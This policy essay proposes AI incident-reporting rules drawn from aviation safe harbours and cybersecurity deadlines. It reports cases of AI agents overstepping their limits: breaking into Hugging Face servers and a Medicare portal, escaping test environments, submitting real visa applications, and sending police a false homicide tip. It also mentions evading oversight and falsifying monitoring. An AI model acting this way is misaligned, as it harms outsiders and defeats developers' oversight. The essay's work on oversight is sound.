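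The main objection is the volume of reports. The federal guidance itself advises developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If that is normal, a duty to report every uninstructed action could overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases. It would also fall hardest on the developers that monitor their agents most closely, because they would find the most to report. Behaviour is also harder to define than a death. The term "deceptive techniques" leaves room for argument about whether a model meant to deceive, and "significant" could be disputed in almost every case.

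Behaviour triggers also miss some incidents. A model that helps a user make a weapon may be doing exactly what the user asked, and a chatbot can harm vulnerable people without overstepping any limit its operator set. A standard that dropped the harm trigger would miss both kinds of incident.

These objections apply more to vague behaviour triggers than to behaviour triggers in general. A standard could keep a harm trigger, with thresholds closer to DORA's than to California's, and add a short list of acts that are always reportable: entering an outsider's computer system without permission, disabling or falsifying the developer's monitoring, moving money without authorisation, and copying model weights out of the developer's control. An engineer can check the logs for most of these acts without deciding what the model intended. Developers could report less serious oversteps as periodic totals.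 With such a list, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach as soon as it knew that its agents were in another company's servers, without first having to decide whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

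## Near misses and protection for those who report: the aviation model

A list of acts that developers must always report would cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server, but not one that tries for hours and fails. The failed attempt is a near miss, one step before a harm event on the path that Wei and Heim describe.

Near misses far outnumber disasters, at least in hospitals. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. The ratio for AI agents may be very different, but anyone who studies only disasters will have few cases to learn from. In aviation, mid-air collisions are also too rare to count directly, so *Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory* estimates how likely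 they are from four years of Spanish reports on aircraft that flew too close together.

Near misses, which a register of harm events would leave out, also show which safeguard held. Suppose an agent tries to log in to a company's database and fails. If the developer's network filter blocked the attempt, the developer's controls worked, but if it failed only because the company had changed its password the day before, the developer had no working control.

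In their October 2026 guidance, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control near-miss" as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. An agent that breaks into an empty server has already caused an incident under this definition, whereas the break-in is a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition if it harms nobody. A standard has to choose between the two, and the federal definition is easier to apply because a developer's logs show broken controls more reliably than harm.

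### How American aviation collects reports

American aviation has a compulsory reporting channel for accidents and several voluntary ones for lesser events. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot regulate or fine anyone. An accident means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The aircraft's operator must notify the board immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The operator must also file a written report within ten days of an accident.

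A few near misses are reportable by law. The international definition of a "serious incident", quoted in *The Influence of Visibility on the Opportunity to Perform Flight Operations*, covers incidents whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". Most near misses are less serious, and for those the United States relies mainly on voluntary reports.

The best-known voluntary channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew descended too early after misunderstanding an approach clearance. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

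The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore handed the work to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can all send in reports. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it as the reporter's only proof of having filed. They also remove anything else that could identify the person, including names and exact dates. The rest can go into a public database, and NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

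Reporters get two kinds of protection. Federal aviation regulations bar the FAA from using a report, or anything it learns from one, in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. The FAA may still hear of the mistake some other way, for example from radar data. It can then record a violation, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the case meets four conditions:

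- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not suggest that the person was unfit to hold the licence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These promises bind only the FAA. An employer can still discipline the pilot, and anyone else can still sue.

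Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and each appoints a member to a committee that reviews employees' reports. The members must agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it, such as retraining the employee or changing a procedure. Once they accept a report, the airline does not use it to discipline the employee and the FAA does not seek a legal penalty. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification, or intentional disregard for safety.

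Both programmes protect individuals, but a lesser-known FAA policy protects companies, which makes it the closer precedent for an AI developer. Under Advisory Circular 00-58, an airline that discloses its own violation can avoid a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline told the FAA before the agency found out. The airline must also have stopped the violation at once and must carry out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

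### How strong the evidence is

According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year. They conclude that it has helped the industry learn and revealed information unavailable elsewhere. The volume is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but it does not show how many crashes the system has prevented.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) notes that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes part of the decline to the industry's practice of examining its own failures. That is plausible, but it is hard to work out how much reporting contributed. Over the same decades, airlines also adopted more reliable engines, better simulators, and instruments that warn pilots of nearby terrain and other aircraft, and some of those improvements came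 out of investigations. Reporting's contribution can't be worked out from the number of reports either, because people choose whether to report. A rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to talk.

Better measurements of the effects of reporting exist outside aviation. Wei and Heim cite a finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% when American states required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general. But those reports were compulsory and went to an enforcer, so the result supports reporting in general, not confidential, non-punitive reporting in particular.

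The main attempt to copy ASRS in another industry went badly. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, for reporting close calls on the railways. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how Boeing's culture led to irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs, despite the wider industry's emphasis on safety. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Most ASRS reports come from people who fly, guide and repair aircraft, but the fatal decisions at Boeing were about design. Frontier developers design AI systems, so their role is closer to Boeing's than to a pilot's.

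### Would the model work for AI?

The argument for copying aviation has four premises: that AI near misses have the same causes as the disasters that might follow, that developers and their staff keep near misses quiet for fear of the consequences, that a promise of protection would remove enough of that fear for them to report, and that the lessons would reach other developers while they were still useful.

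The claim about shared causes applies well to AI agents. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had just failed, during the same task, to get non-public data from another agency. Wei and Heim point out that AI failures are probabilistic, so a developer cannot patch them as easily as a security hole. An agent that fails to break in once may succeed on a later attempt with the same instructions. The claim is weaker for harm that builds up over months of conversation with a chatbot, because nobody can identify a moment when disaster almost happened.

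Fear keeps people from reporting errors. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), based on interviews with fifteen laboratory workers and five aviation workers, found the laboratory workers extremely reluctant to report. The sample is tiny, but the contrast makes sense because commercial aviation is legally required to let staff report errors without fear of blame, and the laboratories' risk management has nothing comparable. AI companies also have reasons to worry. After California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, any company lawyer could reasonably ask how a voluntary report might be used.

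Besides fearing punishment, developers have a competitive reason to stay silent, because a detailed account of a failure can reveal to rivals how a company trains and tests its models. No promise from a regulator removes that concern. Even so, OpenAI has published cases of misbehaviour without any safe harbour.

Whether protection would work depends on who is reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, too few for anonymity to protect a company. Protection for companies therefore has to limit how others may use their reports. Employees are easier to keep anonymous, although a manager may still be able to identify an engineer on a three-person test team. Unions help to run ASAP, but Wei and Heim describe them as virtually non-existent in the AI industry.

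The FAA can reassure pilots because it controls the penalty they fear most, the loss of a licence. No single body controls all the main penalties an AI developer might face. A developer might face action from a state attorney general, European regulators, shareholders and the owner of whatever server its agent entered, and a waiver from one does not bind the rest.

Lessons from aviation incidents stay useful because the failures recur. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* covers 170 serious and major incidents that Spain investigated over four years, nearly half of which involved aircraft flying too close together. A confusing approach to an airport can mislead crews from every airline for years. Frontier AI developers, however, replace their models within months, so a report about one model's quirks may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

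The systems around the models change more slowly. Every developer has to restrict what an agent can reach, keep passwords away from it and monitor what it does. GovAI lists recent cases in which agents broke out of test environments into other companies' systems and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A report explaining how the agent got out would still help a developer with a different model. The small number of developers is an advantage here, because a warning needs to reach only a handful of security teams.

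Trying to cover every use of AI would lose that advantage. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack investigators like aviation's. A near-miss system would do better to start with agents that evade their developers' controls, because these cases are similar and the same few companies can act on them.

The case for borrowing parts of ASRS is much stronger than the case for copying it, which is fairly weak. AI incident reporting could use a recipient that does not punish those who report, protection with clear conditions, and quick warnings to others. It can't rely on anonymity for companies, or on voluntary reporting alone when there are so few developers. If two of five developers didn't take part, the system would not receive reports of their near misses.

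### Compulsory or voluntary reports

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory regimes include near misses, mainly because harm-based laws leave out so many incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that even the Hugging Face breach may fall outside the EU's duty to report serious incidents, because "property" in the definition of a serious incident appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. If so, a failed break-in would fall outside it too.

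Legal requirements also produce reports. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, come from device manufacturers that have to send them. But companies may evade a vague requirement. When American rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems that investigators had raised. "Near miss" is a vaguer term than "safety defect", so companies would probably also evade a requirement to report near misses if the rules did not define the term.

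Dixon and Frase, writing for the think tank CSET, propose a system in which organisations would have to report certain listed incidents, individuals and groups could volunteer others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. A federal framework would set minimum requirements for all three kinds of reporting, which agencies could then adapt. Their review of other industries found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Their proposal fixes these problems only if the compulsory list includes the right near misses, because reporting any that are left off would be voluntary.

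Purely voluntary schemes need some other reason for companies to join. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) favours voluntary reports to the government about serious risks, which officials could use to write standards. That is a sensible use of the data, but a company might hesitate to supply evidence for rules it would have to follow. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. This would give them a reason to keep reporting, but the developers with most to hide may never join.

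The federal guidance is also voluntary. It advises organisations to set criteria and severity scores for near misses as well as incidents, and to build ways of stopping an agent quickly when either occurs. It also asks for inbound channels through which outsiders can report problems, and lists affected parties, the government and the public as audiences for an organisation's own reports. The inbound channels usefully add to the aviation model, because the owner of a targeted server may notice a failed break-in before the developer does. But guidance cannot compel a company to report, or protect it from a lawsuit if it does. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed incident information sharing among the areas for further activity.

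European aviation combines compulsory reporting with protection for people who report. An EU regulation requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance technicians and others to report specified safety events. It also bars governments, subject to their criminal law, from taking action over inadvertent breaches that they learn about only from such a report.

A workable AI rule could follow that pattern by extending the short list of always-reportable acts to failed attempts. For example, a developer would have to report an attempted break-in if its own controls failed to stop it. If those controls worked as intended, the developer would only count the attempt in a periodic total. The regulator would then be spared individual reports of routine cases but would still learn of those in which only luck, or somebody else's security, prevented harm. Employees and outsiders could voluntarily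 report anything else.

### Separating reports from liability

In a 2026 article on the EU AI Act, Michael Chatzipanagiotis makes the fullest case for bringing aviation's protections into AI law. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis proposes separating reporting from liability and setting up independent bodies to investigate. Ansari adds that companies, regulators and investigators need to be separate institutions, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

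Separating reporting from liability means that a report, and what investigators learn from it, is used only to improve safety. European aviation already works this way for major accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that the information investigators collect may not be used to punish individuals or pursue legal claims against organisations. A victim can still sue an airline, but has to prove the case with other evidence.

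AI law has so far adopted much weaker versions of aviation's protections. Under the European Commission's template, a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a regulator can still use the report as evidence, which may worry companies. California exempts critical safety incident reports from public-records requests and publishes only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. This keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but does not by itself stop the state from acting on them.

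GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, alongside the compulsory reporting duty it proposes. Protection complements the duty by giving companies a reason to explain what went wrong, which a duty to file reports cannot easily force them to do. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI developers need. It could run for two years and cover only near misses, and officials could then judge whether the reports came sooner and explained more than the ones they already receive.

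The protection would have to come from a statute, since no agency can waive other people's claims. It could bar regulators from basing a penalty on a qualifying report and bar courts from admitting the report as evidence. The original logs, emails and contracts would remain available to anyone with a legal right to them, so that a developer could not withhold an embarrassing file by attaching it to a report.

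### What a safe harbour should exclude

The strongest objection to safe harbours is that they protect negligent companies. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the other duties in a framework for frontier AI. If a company could escape liability by reporting an incident, it would have less reason to prevent the harm.

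That is a good argument against a blanket safe harbour, and aviation doesn't have one. Its "just culture" principle protects people who make honest mistakes while acting in line with their training and experience. According to SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto*, "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". *Just Culture*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, similarly warns that such cases may need further regulatory action.

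"Gross negligence" is harder to apply to AI. Aviation has detailed rules and decades of practice against which to judge a pilot, while developers are still working out what careful testing of an agent looks like. A standard should therefore rely as far as possible on exclusions that someone can check against documents. A company would lose protection in any of these cases:

- The event caused harm. Victims keep all their rights, and the report is admissible.
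- The company knew of the specific hazard and left it in place, or broke its own written safety rules on purpose.
- The report came after the deadline, or after the authorities or the press had found out.
- The report left out or misstated an important fact that the company knew.
- The same failure had happened before and the company had not carried out the fix it promised.

Withholding protection from reports of incidents that caused harm is stricter than some developers would like, and its drawback is that companies will be most guarded about the worst events. But compulsory reports and investigators with legal powers can still uncover what happened in those events.

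Suppose an agent in an internal test finds a hospital's login details in a stray file and uses them to try to enter the hospital's booking system. The developer's network filter should block the request but has an unnoticed gap. The hospital's system rejects the login because the password has expired. Two days later, the developer finds the attempt in its logs. The next day it tells the hospital and the authority, explains the gap, closes it and keeps the evidence. This report would qualify because only an expired password prevented a break-in, and without the report other developers might not think to check their filters for the same gap.

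Now suppose an engineer had pointed out the gap in an email a month earlier, and a manager had decided to leave it open until after a product launch. Everything else is the same, and the company reports just as quickly. It would still have to file the report, but would get no protection, because it had knowingly left the hospital exposed to save itself time. The engineer would still be protected from retaliation. If the company left the email out of its report to qualify for protection, it would lose that protection as soon as the email came to light.

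## Deadlines and recipients: the cybersecurity model

European hospitals and power companies already have to tell their governments about serious cyber incidents, and many companies in the United States will soon have to do the same. Cybersecurity laws specify what event starts the reporting period, how long a company then has to report, and who receives the report. Lawmakers have copied some of these deadlines into AI laws but left out most of the follow-up.

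### Staged reports in cybersecurity

The EU's NIS2 directive (available on EUR-Lex) requires companies to send several reports on the same incident, each fuller than the last. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a company must send an early warning to the national computer security incident response team or another competent authority. The warning can be very short. It is mainly for the company to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

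Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the company sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. A final report on the likely root cause and the remedies is due one month after that notification. If the incident is still ongoing at that point, the company sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

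Splitting the report lets a company warn others before it knows the details. On the first day, it may know only that an intruder is inside its network. If there were a single early deadline, the company would have to guess at the rest, but waiting for a single later report would leave other potential victims unwarned for weeks. NIS2 also counts an incident as significant if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption, so a company can't wait to see how much damage the incident does before reporting it.

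The American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. Under the statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a covered company must report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred, and CISA may not set a shorter deadline. The company must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It must also promptly report substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over and resolved.

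These duties do not bind companies yet, because they begin only on a date set by CISA's final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. Congress passed the law more than four and a half years ago. An AI law that left its deadlines to a later rule could be delayed in the same way.

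The third model serves investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to announce important events on Form 8-K, and in 2023 it added Item 1.05 for cybersecurity incidents. Companies must generally file this public report within four business days of determining that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important (SEC, 2023). The US Attorney General can delay the filing by finding that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

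The four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material. The rule sets no fixed number of days for that decision, but the company must make it "without unreasonable delay after discovery", according to Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). A company that investigates for five weeks and files four days after deciding may have complied, if the five weeks were reasonable.

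### The developer often knows before the victim

CIRCIA applies to a company that "experiences" an incident, and NIS2 applies to incidents that affect a company's own services, so both require the victim to report. That makes sense for ordinary hacking, since the attacker won't report it.

When an AI agent breaks into a system, the developer may know about it weeks before the victim does. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, but Services Australia did not know about it until it opened an email in September. Merken and Scarcella mention another case, in which some of Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A law modelled on CIRCIA would require the three hacked companies to report the breaches, provided that it covered them and they had noticed the intrusions.

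An AI standard can therefore copy the timing of the cybersecurity laws, but it has to put the duty to report on the developer whose system acted. The victim may have its own duty to report, which is useful because the regulator can compare the two accounts. If the developer describes a brief intrusion and the victim's logs show three days of activity, the regulator will know to ask about the discrepancy.

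### Deadlines in the AI rules

The American rows in the table follow the text of SB 53 on the legal research site Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act. The European rows follow the AI Act and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Follow-up |
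|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Optional |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's new AI office; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Optional |
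| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and a serious incident; the outer limit runs from awareness | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not specified |
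| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Awareness that the developer's model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

Illinois belongs with New York, since its clock also starts at a reasonable belief.

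New York and California both require very little in an incident report, although New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days. The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. After that, the developer "may" file an amended report. A developer could describe a loss of control in four sentences on the third day and send the state nothing more, even after finding the cause. The states copied the quick first report from cybersecurity rules but not the follow-up reports that CIRCIA and NIS2 require, and most of the learning comes from those follow-ups.

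Article 55 is currently the more important of the two EU articles for frontier developers. It has applied to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The code of practice sets the reporting deadlines in days that Article 55 lacks, but only for companies that signed it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

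Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models as such. It was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that Article 73 depends on, to as late as December 2027 for most of the uses the act lists and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

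The code's five-day category covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. An agent that breaks into another company's servers fits that category far more easily than it fits California's definition of a critical safety incident.

### Periodic reports and "immediate" disclosure

California and New York also require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, but in New York the state's office has to agree to the change.

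These summaries partly make up for the narrow definition of an incident. A developer whose agents repeatedly escape their test environments may never have a critical safety incident to report, but an honest assessment of internal risk ought to mention the pattern. However, the duty to summarise "any" assessments covers only those that exist, so a developer can report little by assessing little.

The federal government has made a broader demand with less legal backing. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence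 Force, then demanded that developers report incidents with their models immediately and repair any damage quickly. Hoefer adds that within days the task force had asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a channel for developers to alert the federal government to breaches and similar events.

The task force's statement is not legally binding, and "immediately" is a vague deadline. It doesn't specify whether an engineer's suspicion is enough to require disclosure, and a developer cannot disclose an incident it hasn't found. The demand goes further than the state laws in one respect, because it applies even if no one is hurt. Merken and Scarcella reported in September that a bill before Congress would also require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

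### The false tip in Philadelphia

During testing in July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Hoefer writes that the police criticised what they described as a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

None of the rules above appears to have required Anthropic to tell anyone about the tip. The tip is not known to have hurt anyone, so it was not a critical safety incident. The New York and Illinois laws were also not yet in force. The tip did not disrupt Anthropic's own services, and the company had no public shareholders to inform. The White House made its demand only after Anthropic disclosed the case.

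Suppose, though, that every deadline had applied. The published account gives only approximate dates, so assume that the model sent the tip on Monday 27 July, Anthropic detected it on Monday 28 September and the police heard on Monday 5 October. In the last column, the detection date is Monday 30 November and nothing else changes.

| Clock | Due if detected on 28 September | Would notice on 5 October have been in time? | Due if detected on 30 November |
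|---|---|---|---|
| White House: immediately | 28 September | No | 30 November |
| NIS2 early warning: 24 hours | 29 September | No | 1 December |
| CIRCIA, RAISE Act: 72 hours | 1 October | No | 3 December |
| SEC: four business days, if found material on the day of detection | 2 October | No | 4 December |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 3 October | No | 5 December |
| SB 53, Article 73: 15 days | 13 October | Yes | 15 December |

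The strict deadlines would have brought the notice forward by a few days. On these dates, the tip went undetected for 63 days, and Anthropic then took seven days to notify the police. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to 24 hours saves at most 14 days and does not speed up detection.

The problem is worse in the last column, which assumes that Anthropic did not find the tip until the end of November. Each deadline would have fallen nine weeks later, and a Californian developer could have reported on 15 December, 141 days after its model sent the tip, and still been on time. Starting the clock at discovery sets no limit on how late a developer can detect an incident, and it gives the most time to developers that look least for incidents.

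The Medicare breach was different, because OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before it told the agency. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of that delay. A standard should include a deadline that starts at discovery, because it works against companies that delay reporting what they know, but it needs something else for incidents that nobody has found.

### Making late detection count

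One option is to start the reporting deadline from when the developer should have known about the incident. The US rule on health data breaches, issued under HIPAA, treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it had it exercised reasonable diligence. This removes the incentive to avoid looking for incidents. But nobody has settled what reasonable diligence means for a company that runs billions of agent sessions, so the parties would probably argue about it in court years later.

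A deadline that runs from the event is easier to apply, since the logs show when the agent acted. But a limit of, say, 30 days would have put OpenAI in breach before it knew there was anything to report. It could also discourage the kind of retrospective search that uncovered the Medicare case, because a company that expects a fine for every old incident it finds has a good reason to stop looking.

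A better approach would require developers to review the activity of agents with live internet access on a fixed schedule, perhaps within 14 days of each run, using automated monitoring to pick out the runs that a person should read. The 24-hour and 72-hour clocks would start once the developer reasonably believed, based on the review, that something reportable had happened. A developer that found an incident more than 30 days old would have to explain why the scheduled review had missed it. Skipping a review would break the rule, but late discovery alone would not.

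On the assumed dates, that schedule would have required a review of the Philadelphia run by 10 August. Automated monitoring might well have missed the tip, since submitting a web form looks much like ordinary browsing. If so, the developer would at least have learned in August that its monitoring can't tell a practice form from a real one.

A standard also has to define whose knowledge counts as discovery. In a large company, an automated monitor may flag a run on Monday, an engineer may read the alert on Thursday, and a lawyer may conclude two weeks later that the event is reportable. The most sensible discovery date is the day the engineer reads the alert, because an alert alone may be a false alarm, and waiting for the lawyer lets the company control its own deadline.

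### Reporting to a regulator

The regulator is the usual recipient because it can compare reports from different developers and demand more information. New York's reports will go to the state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, which opened a portal on 10 November for large developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's reports go to the state's emergency office.

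Both states also let the public report critical safety incidents, so the Philadelphia police could have tried to file a report if the same thing had happened under a California or New York law that covered it. The offices "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. This priority is odd because outsiders uncovered the OpenAI agents' posts on the German wiki.

Cybersecurity law also sets deadlines for the recipient. Under NIS2, the authority should respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. CISA must make a CIRCIA report available to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. The state AI laws set no such deadlines for the offices that receive reports. After the Medicare breach, nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the Prime Minister's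 office hearing of it, and a deadline on the developer alone would not have shortened that delay.

A developer could easily have to report the same event to three states, the AI Office and the White House's process, in different formats and at different times. CIRCIA partly addresses this problem by letting a company skip the CISA report if it already owes substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

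California and New York have a version of this for AI. Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and failing to follow it then violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that chose it. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California's law does not require one, so its emergency office could learn less than it does now.

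### Telling the people affected

The affected party usually has the most urgent need for the information. A detective who receives a false tip may waste a week on it or question an innocent person, and notifying an office in Sacramento doesn't help prevent either. The reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a developer to tell the affected party. In an emergency, they require the developer to tell an authority, which may not pass the warning on.

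Other laws fill only part of the gap. All 50 US states require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed, Merken and Scarcella note, but a false police tip exposes nobody's data. NIS2 requires companies to notify the recipients of their services, who are their customers, but an AI agent's victims are often strangers to the developer. In the case of the tip, the Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the federal guidance also leaves victims unprotected. The guidance lists affected parties among the audiences for a developer's reports, but it is voluntary.

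A standard should require the developer to notify the affected party first, within 24 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an agent has entered that party's systems or sent it false information. The notice can be as brief as a NIS2 early warning and cover only what the agent appears to have done, when, and whom to call. If nobody acknowledges the notice within a day, the developer should try another route, such as the national cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia shows why, since it went to an address for tips from the public and did not sound urgent.

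There is a case for an exception when a warning could tip off a criminal, for example if someone inside the affected organisation is a suspect. Police can then ask for a delay, but the developer should not be able to delay the warning just to finish its own investigation.

### Warning other developers

Developers that build similar agents may have the same weakness, and they can act on a warning without waiting for a regulator to write a rule. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*, one of the reasons for the law is that reports let the agency spot trends and quickly warn other potential victims. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, who heads the agency's cybersecurity division, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". NIS2 also directs governments to help companies share information on threats and near misses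 with each other.

The state AI laws do little of this. SB 53 allows the state to pass a critical safety incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list competing developers. New York can send reports to other governmental entities. A competing developer would have to wait for an annual summary with the useful detail removed.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Sharing information directly between security teams can be faster than going through any regulator, and companies may speak more freely to each other than to an office that can pass what they say to a prosecutor.

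But the agreement is voluntary, so a member can hold back an embarrassing case, and a developer outside the forum may hear nothing. The three categories also leave it unclear whether members have to share cases where an agent broke rules on its own, with no attacker involved and no new capability. Outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangement works, because the forum does not publish the exchanges.

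A regulator could use the forum without relying on it. When a report describes a weakness that other developers probably share, the regulator would send a short technical warning within a few days to all of them, including those outside the forum, and leave out the reporting company's training methods. The warning about an agent that escaped through a faulty network filter needs to describe only the fault in the filter, not how the company trained the agent.

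### Secrecy and the public

California and New York both exempt critical safety incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. California also exempts reports from whistleblowers, while New York also exempts copies that its office sends to other parts of government.

The best argument for this secrecy is that a report may describe a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed. If the Medicare portal's weakness had become public on the day Services Australia heard of it, anyone could have tried to exploit it before it was fixed. Reports can also contain trade secrets. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

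The exemptions only partly address that last worry. A state attorney general may still see the report, and New York's office must consider sending it to the attorney general where appropriate. NIS2 offers slightly more protection. It provides that "the mere act of notification" does not increase a company's liability, although the facts in the notification may.

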